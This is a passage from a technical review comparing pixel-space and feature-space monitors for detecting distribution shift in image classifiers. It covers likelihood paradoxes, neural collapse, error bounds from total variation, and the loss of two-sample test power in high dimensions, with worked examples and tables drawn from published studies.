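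*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model can be very wrong about the density of house-number images and still never generate one, because probability is density times volume. Suppose a model puts a thousandth of its probability on a foreign cluster that is 10,000 times thinner in one direction than the main one. The density in the foreign cluster is then ten times higher, but only one sample in a thousand comes from it. Simple images vary in fewer directions, so a model can give them a high density with very little probability. This fits both Zhang and colleagues' view that the model is in error and the finding that the error tends to raise the density of simple images.

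Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even a perfectly estimated density depends on how the image is represented. Storing the square root of each pixel value, for example, loses no information, but it multiplies the density at a value x by 2√x, so bright images gain density relative to dark ones. An image could then be classed as an anomaly only because of how it was stored, which should not happen.

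More recently, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an identity from earlier work. For training distribution P, foreign distribution Q and model p_θ,

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits each distribution, and H is entropy, roughly how unpredictable the images are. Foreign images get the higher average likelihood if their entropy is low enough to outweigh the model's poor fit to them. When Kim and Yoon added faint noise to the house numbers, which raises H(Q), the AUROC rose to nearly 1. Like Serrà and colleagues' block averaging, this changed the complexity of the images and little else. The two experiments are the best evidence that complexity causes the effect.

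The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same type of flow on vectors of 1,792 features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which is more than half the number of pixel values in an image. Images of house numbers now had a lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, and likelihood separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 73%.

### Pixels and features on stained tissue

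Nisar, Vasiljević and colleagues (2022) compared a probability density over pixels with network features on the same shift in *Towards Measuring Domain Shift in Histopathological Stain Translation in an Unsupervised Manner*. They trained a network to outline glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, in tissue coloured with a stain called PAS. A second network recoloured slides with four other stains to look like PAS. The recoloured slides looked realistic but contained faint noise that experts could not see. The outlining network's F1 score was 0.907 on real PAS slides and between 0.683 and 0.870 on the recoloured ones.

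The pixel measure used a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from those before it and multiplies the probabilities:

p(x) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Nisar and colleagues trained the likelihood model on PAS images and took the Wasserstein distance between the log-likelihoods of real and recoloured patches. This distance increases whether the likelihoods are too high or too low, which avoids the problem seen with the house numbers. Its correlation with the F1 score was −0.73. For the feature measure, they averaged each filter's output over the image, computed a Wasserstein distance for each filter, and took the mean over filters.

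| Original stain | F1 after recolouring | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sirius Red | 0.870 | 0.119 |
| Jones H&E | 0.849 | 0.097 |
| CD34 | 0.754 | 0.138 |
| CD68 | 0.683 | 0.248 |

They found a stronger correlation for the features, and the four averages in the table give about −0.90. Averaging removes scatter, so that figure is not strictly comparable with −0.73, and it rests on only four stains. The task was also segmentation, which labels every pixel, rather than classification. Still, the pixel measure did much better here than Euclidean distance did on the solar panels, and it detected noise that no expert had noticed. However, training one PixelCNN took about 15 days on four GPUs, while the feature measure used the network they already had.

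### The case for pixels

Pixel marginals and Euclidean distances between images require no training. An engineer can compute them as soon as a camera is installed, before anyone has built a classifier, and retraining or replacing the classifier does not invalidate them. If the same camera feeds a sign classifier and a pedestrian detector, one pixel monitor serves both. Feature distances depend on what one network learned for one task, and a change that this network ignores may still harm the other network.

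Capturing how pixels vary together may not require a deep model either. In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, fitted directly to pixels, was highly competitive with modern density models. For CIFAR-10, that matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries, so fitting it requires many images.

Raw-pixel distances work best for detecting sensor faults. Suppose one of the 3,072 values sticks at zero, and no reference image has a zero there. The KS statistic for that value is then 1, and with only ten images on each side the p-value is about 0.00001, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000016. A single stuck value might never cause a wrong prediction, but whoever maintains the camera would want to know about it. Comparing the marginals also helps locate the fault, since a stuck value affects one position, dirt on the lens affects a patch, and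 a wrong exposure affects the whole image.

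## Why the penultimate layer can separate errors better

A pixel distance doesn't depend on the classifier, so it cannot give extra weight to the changes that cause the classifier's mistakes. A distance on the feature vector h(x) might, and the argument for this has four steps.

1. The predicted class depends on the image only through h(x).
2. Training shrinks the differences between feature vectors of the same class and spreads the classes apart.
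3. Misclassified images therefore tend to have feature vectors that lie between the class clusters or away from all of them.
4. So a distance on h(x) weights changes in the images roughly as the classifier does.

The dependence on h(x) is true by construction. The rest of the argument relies on what training usually does, so it needs evidence.

### How far features must move to change a prediction

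Suppose a change to the image moves its feature vector by Δ. The gap between the score of the predicted class k and the score of a rival class j then changes by (w_k − w_j)·Δ, where w_k is row k of the weight table W. This change is at most ‖w_k − w_j‖ ‖Δ‖, so the prediction cannot switch to class j unless

‖Δ‖ ≥ (z_k − z_j) / ‖w_k − w_j‖.

If the score gap is 6 and the two rows differ by a vector of length 2, the features must move at least 3 units to close the gap. A clearly classified image therefore keeps its predicted class when h(x) moves only slightly, but a small change in pixel space can still change the class because the earlier layers can amplify it. Those layers can also cancel some large pixel changes.

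However, a large movement in h(x) need not change the prediction. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and with ten classes the vectors w_k − w_j span at most nine dimensions. In a network with 512 features, that leaves at least 503 dimensions in which movement has no effect on the output, but an ordinary distance counts this movement in full. This is one reason the distance only roughly tracks changes in the classifier's output.

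### Neural collapse

Networks are trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability they give to the correct class. This loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the probabilities can still move closer to 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the features in this late phase. Let μ_c be the mean feature vector of class c, μ_G the mean over all classes, and C the number of classes. They found four trends, which they called neural collapse:

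- The covariance of the features within each class shrinks towards zero, so that every training image of a class has almost the same feature vector.
- The vectors μ_c − μ_G approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.
- Row c of the weight table W lines up with μ_c − μ_G, up to a scale factor s that all classes share.
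- The network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to h(x).

If the collapse is complete and the offsets in the final layer favour no class, the score gap between two classes is

z_k − z_j = (s/2) (‖h − μ_j‖² − ‖h − μ_k‖²).

In this ideal case, the predicted probabilities depend only on how much nearer h(x) is to one class mean than to the others.

Papyan and colleagues observed the pattern in three types of network on seven datasets. They trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data, with equal numbers of images per class and no data augmentation. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that complete collapse requires training long after the training error reaches zero, but that the same trends appear earlier.

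Collapse also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, carried out about 3,900 training runs and found that collapse required weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero during training. Collapse emerged with the optimiser Adam but not with AdamW, which applies weight decay directly to the weights instead of adding it to the gradient. On a dataset of clothing images, their measure of variation within classes fell by at least 97% with both optimisers, ending at 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW. Their measure of misalignment between weights and class means ended at 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW. AdamW thus still made the classes much tighter, but left the class means less closely linked to the network's decisions.

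All these measurements come from training images, whereas a monitor receives new ones. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between class means. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio approached zero on the training images but not on the test images. They also argue that full collapse on new images is infeasible, because if every new image landed exactly on the mean of its correct class, even a network trained on ten pictures would yield the best possible classifier.

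Researchers interviewed in AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) said they did observe collapse on test data, but much more slowly. The disagreement is partly about whether a reduction in variance counts as collapse. Even a reduction helps monitoring, because tighter classes make it easier to notice a feature vector that belongs to none of them. In Hui and colleagues' experiments, larger training sets gave tighter classes on test images and looser ones on training images, so tightness on the training set is a poor guide to how well a monitor will work.

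### Tight clusters and unfamiliar images

Experiments have given mixed results on whether collapse helps to detect unfamiliar images. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting images of new classes, with a correlation of 0.77. Depth could explain some of this correlation, since later layers also tend to be more collapsed.

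To vary the degree of collapse more directly, Harun and colleagues then placed two extra layers before the classifier and either trained them or froze them in the symmetric arrangement that collapse produces. Freezing them lowered the measure of variation within classes from 0.498 to 0.393. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector still wrongly accepted 65.1% of unfamiliar images, down from 74.0%. Classification error also fell, from 15.1% to 12.6%, so tighter clusters may not be the only cause of the improvement in detection. The detector also used the network's scores instead of a distance in feature space.

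Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found the opposite effect in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A training penalty that pulled each feature vector towards its class centre improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC for detecting foreign images from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray's detector used the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to a class mean rescaled by the covariance of the features, and Ray argues that the penalty distorted this covariance. The difference is small, and Ray trained part of the detector on other images from one of the test collections.

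Larger problems can arise when all the training images are of one kind, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) explain that characteristics shared by all the classes do not help to tell them apart, so training does little to preserve them. On one satellite dataset, the 2,048 features of a 50-layer network varied in only about eight effective directions. On six of their eight datasets, the number of effective directions was close to the number of classes. Training the network to imitate some of the features of a more general network raised the number for the satellite dataset to about 16. Across all eight datasets, it also reduced the rate at which the Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted images of a completely different kind, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. A set of traffic signs from a single camera may well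 have the same problem.

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) also attributes detectors' failures on simple geometric structures to the compression that comes with collapse. The results are compatible if the outcome depends on what makes an image unfamiliar. A new object with an unusual mixture of known features can land in the gaps between tight clusters, where it is easy to detect. But a change in something the network has learned to suppress leaves the image inside a cluster.

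### Where the errors lie

*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) gives an example of an image between two clusters. A handwritten-digit classifier assigned an image of a 6 a probability of 0.495 for 6 and 0.491 for 5. The image was almost equally far from the centres of those two classes, at 0.697 and 0.696, and about 1.2 from the other centres. These distances are between output probabilities, not feature vectors. The network classified the image correctly, but slightly different handwriting could have changed its answer to 5.

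The network makes other errors with high confidence. *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* (2017) distinguishes low-confidence errors near a boundary that the network has learned from errors in a region whose boundary it has missed. If a small group of cats lies deep within the region that the network assigns to dogs, the network will classify them as dogs with high confidence. In *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026), a network for classifying eye scans made a non-trivial share of its errors with a confidence of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, while giving the true class less than about 0.3. *RAT* (2025) found that every confidence score it tested became worse at detecting errors when limited to high-confidence predictions.

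These experiments measured confidence, which the formula for a collapsed network relates to the position of h(x). A confident prediction requires h(x) to be much nearer to one class mean than to any other. If h(x) is close to the mean of the wrong class, the error has a small distance to the nearest mean, just as a correct prediction does. Gogulapati suggests, but does not test, that a similar overlap between feature distance and confidence explains why adding the distance to confidence did not improve error detection on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.39, so they overlapped only partly.

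If h(x) moves at right angles to the plane that contains the class means, its squared distance to every mean grows by the same amount. The differences between the squared distances stay the same, so under the formula the confidence does too. A distance can therefore detect an image that is far from every cluster but still gets a confident prediction. For errors on ordinary test images, though, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) found that scores based on the output probabilities worked best.

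Comparing whole windows can reveal some confident errors that look normal individually. If fog moves a tenth of the signs from one class's cluster into another's, each feature vector may look ordinary, but the proportions of the two clusters change. If equal numbers of signs move in both directions, the proportions stay the same and don't reveal the errors.

### Why discarding information can help

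The network computes h(x) from the pixels, so the features cannot contain any evidence of a shift that the pixels lack. This is the data-processing inequality. It is easy to prove for the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same set A:

TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For any set of feature vectors, there is a corresponding set of images, namely all those whose feature vectors belong to it, and the two sets have the same probability. The largest difference over sets of images must therefore be at least as great as the largest difference over sets of feature vectors:

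TV(p_h, q_h) ≤ TV(p_x, q_x).

Here p_x and q_x are the distributions of images in the reference data and in use, and p_h and q_h are the distributions of their feature vectors h(x). Anyone who has the pixels can compute h(x) and run the feature test, so the best possible pixel test is at least as powerful as the best possible feature test.

The tests that monitors run are far from optimal, so features can still improve on raw pixels. Suppose a patch of 100 pixels brightens by 0.1 standard deviations, and each pixel has independent Gaussian noise. The KS distance between the old and new distributions of any one pixel is only 0.04. A filter that averages the patch preserves the rise of 0.1 but reduces the noise to a tenth, so the KS distance for the average is 0.38. In a window of 25 images, the mean of one pixel would shift by half a standard error, and the mean of the patch average would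 shift by five standard errors.

Averaging combines into one number the evidence that separate pixel tests would leave scattered. It adds no new evidence, because the total variation distance between the full 100-pixel distributions is also 0.38. A trained network's many filters improve the ratio of signal to sampling noise if the shift affects the patterns they respond to. Testing fewer values usually reduces the noise further.

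The example also shows that a KS distance can increase from pixels to features. The Wasserstein distance can increase too, because it depends on the scale of the values. A larger distance in feature space is therefore not evidence that the features contain more information.

Features can also separate errors better when they don't respond to harmless changes. Hui and colleagues describe a network that learns only to distinguish animals from objects such as ships and trucks. If its features collapsed completely on new images, every image would map to one of two points. Replacing all the birds with cats would then leave the feature distribution unchanged, and the swap would do no harm because both belong to the class "animals".

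### A bound on the change in error

The total variation distance also limits how far accuracy can fall, under one condition. Let e(h) be the probability that the prediction is wrong for an image with feature vector h. If the label probabilities given h are the same in use as in the reference data, then e(h) is also the same, and the error rate changes by

err_q − err_p = ∫ e(h) [q_h(h) − p_h(h)] dh.

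Because e(h) is between 0 and 1, this integral is largest if the classifier is always wrong where q_h exceeds p_h and always right elsewhere. It then equals the total variation distance. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a fall in the error rate, so

|err_q − err_p| ≤ TV(p_h, q_h) ≤ TV(p_x, q_x).

Suppose a camera's software always sets the darkest pixel in a photograph to 0. After an update, it also adds 0.1 to every pixel value and caps the results at 1. The darkest pixel is now always 0.1, so no new image matches an old one, and the pixel distance is 1. The classifier first subtracts each image's average brightness, which cancels the change exactly unless some pixels were capped. If capping affects 2% of images, and their new feature vectors match none in the reference data, the feature distance is 0.02.

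If the error rate was 1% before the update, the bound from the feature distance guarantees that it is now at most 3%. The bound from the pixel distance is also correct, but it is useless because it allows any error rate up to 100%.

The bound is a special case of a result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) presents their bound on the new error rate as the sum of the old error rate, the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, and a term for any change in the labelling. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the total variation version over-pessimistic because it allows the errors to fall on any set of inputs, including sets that no classifier of the chosen type would get wrong. Ben-David and colleagues also derived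 a tighter bound that takes the type of classifier into account.

An operator cannot get this guarantee directly from monitored samples. Two finite samples of continuous feature vectors normally have no vector in common, so the total variation distance computed directly from them is 1 even without a shift. The KS distance for a single feature is easy to estimate, but it covers only sets of the form "values up to x" and can be smaller than the total variation distance, never larger. A small KS distance therefore does not guarantee a small change in error.

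### When the same features get different labels

The condition that the label probabilities given h stay the same is also stronger than it looks. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, start with the extreme case of a function that gives every input the same feature vector. Every distance between feature distributions is then zero, even if the accuracy changes.

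They then construct a case in which the features are useful. The original inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have label 1. The new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have label 1. All other inputs have label 0. A rule that assigns label 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is right for both sets.

Now let the feature be x + 1 for the original inputs and x − 1 for the new ones. Both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every distance between them is zero. But label 1 belongs to the upper half of the original features and the lower half of the new ones, so a classifier that uses this feature and labels every original input correctly will mislabel every new one. The distance between the raw inputs is 1, so a monitor on the raw values would have detected the shift.

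This can happen even under covariate shift, when the label probabilities for each image stay the same. The label probabilities for a feature vector are an average over all the images that share it, so they change if the mix of those images changes. Suppose a network gives the same feature vector to signs that ban lorries and signs that ban buses, and always classifies them as "no lorries". In the reference set, 99% of these signs ban lorries, but on a new route half of them ban buses. If all the images show these signs, the error rate rises from 1% to 50% while the feature distance stays at zero. The pixel distance is 0.49, equal to the rise in the error rate.

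In pure concept shift, the pixel distance is zero as well.

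## Why tests weaken as dimensions multiply

The distances in the previous section compare whole distributions, but a monitor has only a window of images, so it must also distinguish a shift from chance differences between samples. This usually gets harder as the number of coordinates grows, though how much harder depends on the test and on what the extra coordinates contain. Pixels seem to be at a disadvantage, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a ResNet-18 feature vector has only 512.

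### One shift in more and more dimensions

Suppose the reference set and the window each contain 100 points with d coordinates. The coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the window's mean has shifted by one standard deviation in one direction. A simple test statistic is the squared distance between the two sample means.

In each coordinate, the difference between two means of 100 values has variance 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02. Without a shift, the squared distance in d dimensions therefore averages 0.02d, with a standard deviation of 0.02√(2d). The shift adds 1 to the average, regardless of d. With 3,072 coordinates, the squared distance averages 61.4 without the shift and 62.4 with it, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of about 1.6.

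Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, give the power of such a test. For a weak shift and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it is approximately

power ≈ Φ(−1.645 + nΨ²/√(8d)),

where n is the number of points in each set, Ψ is the length of the shift in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard Gaussian. The table gives the second term for n = 100 and Ψ = 1. The power comes from their fuller formula, which allows for the extra variation that the shift itself adds.

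| Coordinates | Chance variation (standard deviation) | Size of the shift in those units | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.09 | 10.7 | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 3.5 | 91% |
| 512 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 47% |
| 3,072 | 1.57 | 0.6 | 16% |

Every coordinate adds chance variation, but the shift lies in only one direction. Reducing the 3,072 coordinates to 11 would raise the test's power from 16% to over 99%, provided the shifted direction is among those kept. If the reduction discards that direction, the test raises an alarm only 5% of the time, as it would with no shift.

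The power depends on n/√d, so quadrupling the number of coordinates about doubles the number of images needed. Detecting a shift of the same length in standard deviations would require roughly 2.4 times as many images with 3,072 pixel values as with 512 features.

An engineer who knew the direction of the shift could measure along it alone, and the difference between the means would then be about seven times its standard deviation in any number of dimensions. When the direction is unknown, the test loses power because it has to search all the other directions too. Ramdas and colleagues prove that no test can guarantee more power against a shift of a given length in an unknown direction when all directions have the same variance. They also show that MMD with a Gaussian kernel, at bandwidths well above the median rule's, has the same power in large samples as a test designed only for differences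 in means.

### Fair comparisons between dimensions

MMD nevertheless had a reputation for working well in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues attribute this partly to a confusion between estimating a distance and testing whether it is zero. The error in estimating the squared MMD is at most of order 1/√n in any dimension. But the true value shrinks as the dimension grows. For the shift in the example and a bandwidth of √d, which is of the same order as the median distance, it is about

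MMD² ≈ 1 / (e(d + 2)).

The true value is 0.0036 for 100 coordinates and 0.00012 for 3,072. A bound of order 0.1 on the error is too loose to show whether 0.00012 differs from zero. As the number of coordinates d grows, the true value shrinks in proportion to 1/d, but the chance variation in the estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d. The ratio of the true value to the chance variation therefore falls as 1/√d, as in the table.

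The choice of simulated shifts also caused confusion. A researcher who adds dimensions to a simulation must decide whether the new coordinates shift as well. In one 2012 paper, Gretton and colleagues moved the mean from the origin to (1, 1, …, 1) and found that power barely depended on dimension. In another 2012 paper, they moved it to (1, 0, …, 0), and power fell quickly as dimension increased.

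Reddi and colleagues propose comparing dimensions only on "fair" alternatives, for which the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions stays constant. This divergence limits how well any test can tell the distributions apart. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every direction, it is

KL = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (2σ²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means. With σ = 1, a shift of (1, 0, …, 0) gives 0.5 in any dimension, so the comparison is fair. A shift of (1, 1, …, 1) gives d/2, or 1,536 with 3,072 coordinates. Each new coordinate then brings fresh evidence of the shift, and the problem becomes easier as the dimension grows. In the example above, such a shift would exceed the chance variation about 1,960 times over.

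Against fair alternatives, the power of MMD fell roughly as a power of the dimension d at every bandwidth tested. Changes in spread are even harder to detect. If the variance of a single coordinate changes from 1 to 4, the squared MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/d² when the median rule sets the bandwidth.

Real shifts can resemble either kind. A change of exposure moves all pixel values together, like (1, 1, …, 1), whereas a fault in one pixel changes only that pixel's value, like (1, 0, …, 0). Holding KL divergence constant makes comparisons across dimensions fair, but it does not predict which shifts will occur in a camera's images.

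### The cost of the Bonferroni correction

Testing 3,072 pixel values separately looks expensive, because the Bonferroni correction divides the level of each test by 3,072. The critical KS gap rises much less than this suggests. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, examine when the following bound holds without a shift:

P(√(nm/(n + m)) · KS ≥ M) ≤ 2 exp(−2M²).

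The bound holds exactly for two sets of equal size when each has at least 458 values. With 100 values in each set, the true probability exceeds the bound by less than 0.3%. Setting the bound equal to 0.05/K for K variables gives a critical gap of 0.1 × √ln(2K/0.05) with 100 images in each set.

| Variables tested | 1 | 32 | 512 | 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical KS gap | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

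Large gaps are exponentially rare in unshifted data, so a slightly higher threshold compensates for thousands of extra tests. Keeping the same threshold for 3,072 pixel values as for 512 features takes only 18% more images.

If the shift in the worked example affects a single pixel, that pixel's true KS gap is 0.38. The corrected test would detect it at least three-quarters of the time, compared with 16% for the squared distance between means. But if a shift of the same total length spreads evenly over all 3,072 pixels, each pixel moves by only 0.018 standard deviations. The KS gap for each pixel is then 0.007, far too small to detect, while the squared distance would still detect the shift 16% of the time.

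Testing each variable separately works best when a shift is concentrated in a few variables. This may be one reason Rabanser and colleagues found that separate tests performed about as well as MMD.

### When all distances look alike

Distances between pairs of points also become more alike as dimensions multiply. In the example, two points from the same set are typically about √(2d) apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. That standard deviation is about a fifth of the typical distance with 11 coordinates, but little more than 1% with 3,072, where the typical distance is about 78.4. With 3,072 coordinates, the shift increases the typical distance between points from different sets by only 0.006.

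Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, work out what this does to the energy distance, a relative of MMD:

ED = 2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖.

Here x and x′ are random points from one distribution, and y and y′ are from the other. In principle, the energy distance (ED) is zero only if the distributions are identical. But if the coordinates depend only weakly on one another, ED approaches, as the number of coordinates grows, an approximation that is zero whenever the two distributions have the same means and the same total variance. When the variance of every coordinate was doubled, ED was within 2% of this approximation with as few as 20 coordinates.

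The test can therefore miss a change that makes half the pixels more variable and the other half less variable by the same amount. To fix this, Chakraborty and Zhang replace the Euclidean distance with √Σ|xⱼ − x′ⱼ|. In high dimensions, this version still responds to any change in the distribution of a single coordinate, but not to a change only in the dependence between coordinates.

MMD loses information in the same way. When all the distances lie in a narrow range, a smooth kernel is almost a straight line over that range, and average squared distances depend only on means and variances. More images can restore the lost sensitivity. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, derive how quickly the total number of images N must grow with d:

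- If N grows more slowly than √d, MMD mainly detects differences in means and total variance.
- If N grows more slowly than d^(3/2), it mainly detects differences in means and covariances.
- If N grows more slowly than d^(7/2), it mainly detects differences in the first four moments, which are averages of products of up to four coordinates.

These growth rates give a sense of scale, though they are not cut-offs. The value of d^(3/2) is about 36 for 11 coordinates, 11,600 for 512 and 170,000 for 3,072. A few hundred images may be enough to reveal subtle changes in the shape of a distribution with 11 coordinates, but probably not in one with 512.

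### Estimating a covariance matrix

So far, every direction has had the same variance. Real features vary more in some directions than in others, which is why some monitors use the Mahalanobis distance. The squared distance between a feature vector h and a class mean μ is (h − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ), where S is a covariance matrix.

For 512 features, the estimated covariance matrix S has 131,328 distinct entries. A sample of 100 images varies in at most 99 directions around its mean, so the estimated variance is zero in every other direction and S has no inverse. With more images than features, the inverse exists but can be badly wrong. For Gaussian features, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of a new image is too large by a factor of about n/(n − d − 2), where n is the number of images and d the number of features. With 512 features, this factor is 2.1 for 1,000 images and 1.1 for 5,000, the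 number of training images in each CIFAR-10 class.

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated this problem with 2,000 independent features. The true distance of an ordinary point from the mean is about 45. When they fitted the covariance to 5,000 points, a point had to be more than 62 from the mean to stand out as an outlier. With 20,000 points, it had to be more than 50 away. With 5,000 points, the distance could not separate ordinary new points from outliers shifted by eight standard deviations, although much larger shifts remained obvious. Setting the threshold on held-out images prevents false alarms caused by inflated distances, but it does not make these milder outliers easier to find.

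Hotelling's test applies the same rescaling to the difference between two sample means. Ramdas and colleagues cite a 1996 proof by Bai and Saranadasa that the test's power falls to the false-alarm rate as the number of dimensions approaches the number of images.

One remedy is to pool all the classes and estimate a single matrix. Others are to keep only each feature's variance or to use plain Euclidean distance. Maciejewski and colleagues compared these options for detecting single unfamiliar images, using 2,048 features from a ResNet-101 and 1,664 from a DenseNet-169, another convolutional network. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 other classes. The table gives AUROCs.

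| Network and training set | Unfamiliar images | Euclidean | Variances only | Shared matrix | Matrix per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.893 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.859 |
| DenseNet-169, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.752 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| DenseNet-169, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.694 |

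Euclidean distance was best in three of the four rows, and neither version with a full covariance matrix was best in any. But on images of random noise, both full-matrix versions separated the outliers perfectly with both networks, while the simpler distances fell slightly short with at least one. How much modelling the covariance helped therefore depended on the kind of outlier as well as the number of images.

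### The objection from intrinsic dimension

Most results on loss of power assume that added coordinates vary largely independently of the existing ones. Yan and Zhang, for instance, require the variance in every direction to stay bounded as coordinates are added. Photographs violate this condition because a brighter scene raises thousands of pixel values together.

*Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (Cheng and Xie, 2021) studies data that lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with few dimensions inside a space with many. Cheng and Xie rotated an image of a handwritten 8 by angles between 0 and 90 degrees. The angle determines every pixel, so the images form a curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many pixels each image has.

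They prove that a kernel test can detect a difference between two densities on the manifold if the integral of its square exceeds a constant times

n^(−2β/(k + 4β)),

where n is the total number of images, k is the intrinsic dimension, and β, which is at most 2, measures how smooth the densities are. The number of pixels does not appear. A high intrinsic dimension still hurts, though. With β = 2, ten times as many images reduce the smallest difference covered by the guarantee by a factor of 2.8 if k = 1, but only 1.2 if k = 50.

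To test the theory, Cheng and Xie compared two sets of rotated 8s with different distributions of angles. The power did not decline when they increased the image size from 100 to 1,600 pixels. This comparison is also fair by the standard of constant KL divergence, because the divergence between the two sets of images equals that between the two distributions of angles, provided each angle gives a different image. The result differs from that of the Gaussian simulations because each new coordinate in those simulations is independent noise, whereas each new pixel of the 8 is another function of the same angle.

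Real cameras also add noise that is largely independent from pixel to pixel. The theorem still holds for noise up to roughly the kernel bandwidth divided by the square root of the number of pixels, with images scaled so that their overall magnitude does not grow with resolution. In the experiment, noise with a standard deviation of 20, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, hardly affected the test's power at four of the five bandwidths but reduced it at the narrowest.

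### How fine a change moments can detect

Under the manifold theorem, the kernel should narrow as the number of images grows, but the median rule does not narrow it. For the rotated 8s, the test had more power with a bandwidth of 20 per pixel than with the median rule's value of about 70. Cheng and Xie also compared two sets of about 6,000 MNIST digits, where 2.5% of the images in one set came from a small group of similar-looking digits. The test detected this difference more clearly with a bandwidth of 25 per pixel than with the median rule's 93.

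Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, derives a law that helps to explain why. Suppose the data lie between −1 and 1, and a fraction f of them forms a feature of size ε, such as a small cluster. A test that uses polynomials of degree N, which amounts to comparing moments up to order N, can detect the feature reliably only if

N ≥ ln(1/f) / (2ε).

A low-degree polynomial cannot have a tall, narrow peak. If a polynomial of degree N stays between −1 and 1 outside a region of size ε, it can rise to at most about exp(2Nε) inside. To make a fraction f of the data stand out from the rest, the peak must reach about 1/f, so N must be at least about ln(1/f)/(2ε).

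For a cluster that contains 5% of the images and has size 0.1, the test needs moments up to at least order 15. A test of means and covariances uses moments only up to order 2, so the cluster would need a size of at least 0.75, comparable to the spread of the whole dataset. Even moments up to the required order may not be enough. Kaleche constructs a ring with the same mean, covariance and fourth-order moments as a filled disc.

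The law limits only polynomial tests, and MMD with a narrow Gaussian kernel is not one. But with a wide kernel in many dimensions, MMD behaves much like a comparison of low-order moments, so it is likely to miss small clusters too. Kaleche's rule is to match the bandwidth to the size of the change. In experiments on numerical representations of newsgroup posts and news articles, the best bandwidth was typically 1.12 times that size. Individual estimates ranged from 0.65 to 4.07, partly because detection sometimes peaked again at a bandwidth close to the overall spread of the data. When a change left the mean and covariance intact, MMD had an AUROC of 0.60 with the bandwidth set by the median rule and 1.00 with a quarter of that bandwidth or less.

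Whether the median rule works well depends on the scale of the shift, which also explains the conflicting advice about it. A shift in the mean moves the whole dataset, so a bandwidth on the scale of the dataset, such as the median distance, is sensible. A new cluster of similar images is a local change and needs a narrower kernel. An operator who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can combine several bandwidths, as long as the threshold allows for the extra tests.

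### What remains of the case against pixels

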